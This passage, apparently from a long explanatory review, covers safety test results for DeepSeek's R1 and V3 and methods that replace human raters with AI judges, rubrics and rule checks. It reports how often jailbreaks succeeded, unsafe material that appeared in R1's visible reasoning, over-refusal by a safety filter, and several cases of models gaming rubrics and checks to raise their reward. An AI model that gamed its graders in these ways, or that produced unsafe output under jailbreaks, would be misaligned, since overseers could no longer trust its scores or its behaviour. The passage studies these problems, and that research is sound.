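| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |

DeepSeek describes R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is roughly true for plain questions, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because its results include any outside filters that OpenAI applies. V3 without its filter is a fairer comparison, and it did much better than R1 on jailbreaks. DeepSeek also says R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions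 with its filter and 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model in the test.

R1's visible chain of thought adds to the problem. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58% for safety when the judge saw only the final answer and 35% when it also saw the reasoning. Many of R1's failures on this test were about copyright, such as writing out song lyrics on request, so it helps with violence less often than the low score suggests. But the 23-point gap means R1 often wrote unsafe material in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. The long reasoning of the two SFT models in Cho and colleagues' study may have raised their harmfulness scores in a similar way.

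R1-Zero had no safety reward, so it is plausibly even less safe than R1, but this is untested. The opposite is possible because R1 also learned to answer general requests helpfully, while R1-Zero follows instructions so poorly that it might fail to carry out some harmful ones.

DeepSeek's filter gives unusually direct evidence about knowing and following a rule, because the filter is mostly V3 itself. A keyword list first flags risky conversations. V3 then reads each flagged conversation alongside 11 written safety standards and decides whether the service should withdraw the answer. When V3 reviewed its own answers in this way, unsafe ones fell from 17.6% to 5.3%, and from 36.4% to 2.3% under jailbreaks. So V3 could recognise many of its own answers as violations, but this had not stopped it from writing them. (The filter also withdrew many answers that were not unsafe. On plain questions,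 refusals rose by about 17 points and unsafe answers fell by about 12.)

V3 had been through SFT and reinforcement learning, so this doesn't prove that pretraining alone taught it the standards. Pretraining is still the most likely source of the knowledge, since the text contains many discussions of what is illegal, cruel or dangerous. But it doesn't give the model a reason to prefer the acceptable answer, and the most likely text after a request for a fake invoice may be a fake invoice.

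R1 gave safe, relevant answers to 69% of the plain questions and 12% of the jailbreaks, which changed the text around the question. The same weights produced both results, so R1's behaviour varied this much without any change in what it had learned about right and wrong.

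## Replacing human raters with AI judges, rubrics and rule checks

DeepSeek's filter used V3's verdicts only to withdraw answers that V3 had already written. Developers can also use such verdicts as a reward during training, as DeepSeek did when V3 ranked answers for R1. The AI judge can apply general principles or a list of criteria for each request. For instructions such as a word limit, a short program can check the answer instead.

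### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic assistants to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

The first stage started with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. The model noted that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its new answer advised against it. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random for each round, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions together with ordinary helpful answers. The first revision usually removed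 most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they revised their answers without them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another language model was asked, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better fit one of the principles, for example which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the labels.

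A label of this kind can express doubt, which a single human choice can't. If the judge gives the first answer a probability of $p$, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A judge that reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%. A probability of 99% trains the reward model to score the chosen response 4.6 points above the other. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the target gap to at most 0.41 points. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

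Crowdworkers then talked to the assistants and compared their answers. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI labels were less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and they were almost never evasive. However, Anthropic had collected the human labels by simply asking workers for the less harmful answer, which rewarded refusals. In the new test, workers were told to prefer answers that explained the objection, so the human-labelled assistant was judged by a standard it had not been trained to meet. The result shows that AI labels can serve a written aim well, but it is weaker evidence that they work better than human labels collected for the same aim.

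Constitutional AI also provides little evidence about restoring usability without human raters, because Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so 43% of the comparisons came from people. They expected that a pretrained model and extensive prompting could replace the human labels too, but left this to later research.

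### Replacing the helpfulness labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI preference labels using Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained one set of small models on human labels and another on labels from a larger PaLM 2 model, then had people evaluate both sets.

| Human evaluation | SFT only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | – | 73% | 71% |
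| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Training with AI labels produced about nine tenths of the gain from human labels on the first two tasks, measured in log-odds, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. In direct comparisons, people liked the models trained with AI labels and those trained with human labels equally. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because a model that refused everything would also score well.

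The labelling model had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, so the method did not simply pass on RLHF from an older assistant. In another version, the starting model was also the judge and scored each answer from 1 to 10. People preferred the trained model's helpful replies to the starting model's 66% of the time, so the starting model could evidently identify better answers than it usually produced.

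AI feedback is now a routine part of training commercial models. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as central to the method Claude uses to critique and revise its own responses. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. The earlier constitution listed separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic thinks reasons carry over better to unfamiliar situations. Developers still use human input as well. OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.5, but doesn't specify how much of it consists of preference labels.

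### Agreement between AI judges and people

With the best prompts, Lee and colleagues' AI judge agreed with the human label on 78% of pairs of summaries, 69% of pairs of helpful replies and 72% of pairs of harmless ones. They compare the figure for summaries with the 73–77% agreement between people on the same kind of data. This comparison favours the judge, because it was tested only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. Agreement depended heavily on model size, and on summaries it fell to 63% for the smallest model. Newer models probably do better, but no judge can match every label when people disagree among themselves.

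A judge's rate of agreement with people also doesn't show what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose two judges each match people's choices on 75 of 100 pairs. The first makes its 25 mistakes at random, while the second makes all of its mistakes on pairs where the better answer is shorter, because it is biased toward long answers. A reward model trained on many labels from the first judge will still learn roughly the right ranking, with smaller gaps between scores, but one trained on labels from the second will learn to reward length.

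*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

An AI judge's score combines the answer's real quality, the judge's bias and random noise. A model in training can raise its reward by exploiting the bias without improving its answers. Known biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is good.

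Some biases are easy to reduce. Lee and colleagues found that which answer came first influenced their judges, especially the small ones. They therefore averaged over both orders, much as DeepSeek later did with V3. *Reward Engine* (2026) still lists sensitivity to position and presentation among the weaknesses of AI judges. Sensitivity to presentation is harder to reduce because there is no equivalent of swapping the order.

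### Turning a list of criteria into a reward

A rubric makes the judge's task narrower. The idea has roots in Constitutional AI, but where a constitution applies the same principles to everything, a rubric usually lists what a good answer to one particular request should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

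$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An AI judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall counts for 0.9. The formula reduces to RLVR when there is only one criterion and a program can check it.

Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks about taking ibuprofen for back pain. The rubric gives credit for warning about bleeding (essential), advising the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor (important), mentioning heat or rest (optional) and not telling the patient to stop the blood thinner (avoiding a pitfall). An answer that does everything except mention heat or rest scores 2.6/2.9 = 0.90, while one that leaves out only the bleeding warning, the one essential item, still scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights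 brittle, and got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using GRPO with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
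|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by AI worked about as well as rubrics written by people when the AI had a good answer to work from. Without one, the AI's rubrics still produced about two thirds of the 12-point gain over plain scoring. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat comparison with a reference answer, but the lead is only 0.3 points, which is almost certainly noise.

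Training and testing both used rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so a model that had learned what this judge rewards would score well whether or not a doctor would approve of its answers. Better evidence comes from a separate science experiment with a multiple-choice test, where scores depended little on how the judge rates answers. There, the rubric-trained model scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than the model trained on plain scores.

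Human input to this process came from the doctors' criteria and some of the reference answers (stronger models had written others). It probably also came from whatever human feedback OpenAI had used to train the judge.

### Writing, research reports and self-judging

The quality of a story or an essay is harder to break into rubric items than medical advice, which contains facts that a rubric can list. *Writer-R1* (2026) tries to do this with a separate rubric for each writing request. Each item has a name, a scope and a description of what each range of scores means, and the judge gives a whole-number score and comments for each one. A dull story could still score reasonably well when plot, style and structure are judged separately.

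For such tasks, the reward still usually comes from people's preferences. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) finds that most approaches to creative writing and open-ended conversation rely on reward models trained on human preference data, and that the limited supply of this data often leads models to learn style instead of substance. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that non-experts' preferences can't establish that writing is of expert quality. It instead proposes a reward trained to recognise expert writing, which replaces the raters' judgment with that of experts.

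Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with checkable rewards for tasks such as maths. For tasks without a checker, such as research reports, the model scored its own output against rubrics, and these scores also served as rewards. An AI judge checked simulated tool-use tasks against rubrics to select good training examples.

Self-judging is cheap, and Lee and colleagues' 66% result suggests that it can work. But a model that has learned a false claim may put it in a report and then mark the report as accurate. Kirchner and colleagues raised a related concern about verifiers as large as the model they were checking. Checkable tasks can show how good a self-judge is at maths, but they are weaker evidence of how well it judges a report. One study cited in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) found that training on both rule-checked and rubric-based rewards worked better than training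 on either alone. The two rewards make different mistakes, since a rubric can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct answer, which a checker misses.

### How models exploit rubrics

Meeting a rubric criterion is easier than achieving the quality it stands for. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He and colleagues saw models add long assessments of their own answers, which led the judge to wrongly mark criteria as met. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that models learn to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while their answers get worse overall.

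One remedy, from He et al., is to add criteria that specifically forbid the tricks. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. If "well-organized" is left out half the time, the bulleted summary gets no credit for it on those steps. The other steps still reward the summary and none directly penalises it, so dropout should slow the habit more reliably than it prevents it.

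### Instructions that a program can check

Many requests include conditions that a program can check without a judge, such as a word limit, a required keyword, or the use of only lowercase letters. IF-Eval, the test on which R1-Zero did so badly, contains 25 types of these conditions.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used rule checks as rewards. They wrote 29 new types of condition for training, added the 25 from IF-Eval, and attached up to six at a time to ordinary requests. They also made IFBench, a test with 58 types that the models had not trained on. They mainly started from a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already had SFT and preference training.

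| Model | IF-Eval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same, then RL on rule checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, then RL on rule checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, then RL on rule checks | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Training with rule checks made models much better at following exact instructions, including types they hadn't practised. The skill was still somewhat specific to the training examples, as a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than one trained on the full range. Models also had some of the ability before this training, since *VerIF* (2025) found that models with only SFT scored over 20% higher on IF-Eval with 64 attempts than with one.

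The training lowered the overall quality of the model's answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points, more than half of what preference training had added, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers lower than before when judging only how well they met the main request, ignoring the special conditions. In the most extreme example, a problem about the best price for a flower shop came with a minimum length and a list of words to include. The model wrote the required words over and over in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices.

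After training on rule checks alone, the base model scored higher on IF-Eval than DeepSeek-R1 but almost never won a comparison on open-ended requests. It scored only 15.3% on school maths. A 7-billion-parameter base model in Yue and colleagues' study scored 34.5% on harder problems, so the model trained on rule checks may have failed to present its answers properly. IF-Eval was a useful sign of R1-Zero's poor usability because DeepSeek had not trained R1-Zero on it, but it is much less reliable for a model trained on the same 25 types of condition.

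To restore quality, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. If $V$ is the reward from the rule checks and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

If a request's only condition is a word limit worth 1 point, a good answer within the limit scores 2 and a bare list of keywords within the limit scores 0.5. An excellent answer one word over the limit scores 0, so training still rewards the list of keywords more than the excellent answer.

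Adding the preference reward recovered about 10 of the 12 points lost on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues say instruction following was only slightly lower than with rule checks alone. That is true on IF-Eval, but on IFBench the model kept less than a quarter of its gain. The runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers sampled per prompt, so the preference reward may not have caused the whole drop.

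### Whether feedback has been removed or moved

The case that human feedback has been removed is strongest for labels on individual answers. Lee and colleagues trained models on AI labels, with no human comparisons of answers, and people liked the results as much as those of RLHF. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the model that judged harm had only been pretrained, and its prompt included a few examples of the labelling task. A rule check such as a word counter contains no learned preferences that could transfer to the model being trained.

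But in each case people made related judgments elsewhere. They wrote the 16 principles, the criteria for HealthBench and the conditions for IFBench. They also wrote the pretraining text from which the judge learned what people call wise, polite or harmful. Sixteen sentences can replace tens of thousands of labels because the judge already has this knowledge, and each principle selects which part of it to apply.

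Bai and colleagues point out that compressing preference labels into a few principles makes it easier to see what is being rewarded. People can read 16 principles and object to one, but nobody can read 100,000 labels and say what they reward. Readers still can't tell from the principles how a judge will apply them. Lee and colleagues' largest and smallest judges differed by 15 percentage points in how often they agreed with people about summaries.

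People still reacted to what the models wrote. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it scolded users and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. Similarly, He and colleagues added criteria after seeing how their models fooled the judge. Both teams were giving human feedback on patterns of behaviour rather than on pairs of answers. This takes far fewer judgments, but someone has to notice the pattern first. Bai and colleagues also still collected more than 18,000 human comparisons to evaluate their assistants.
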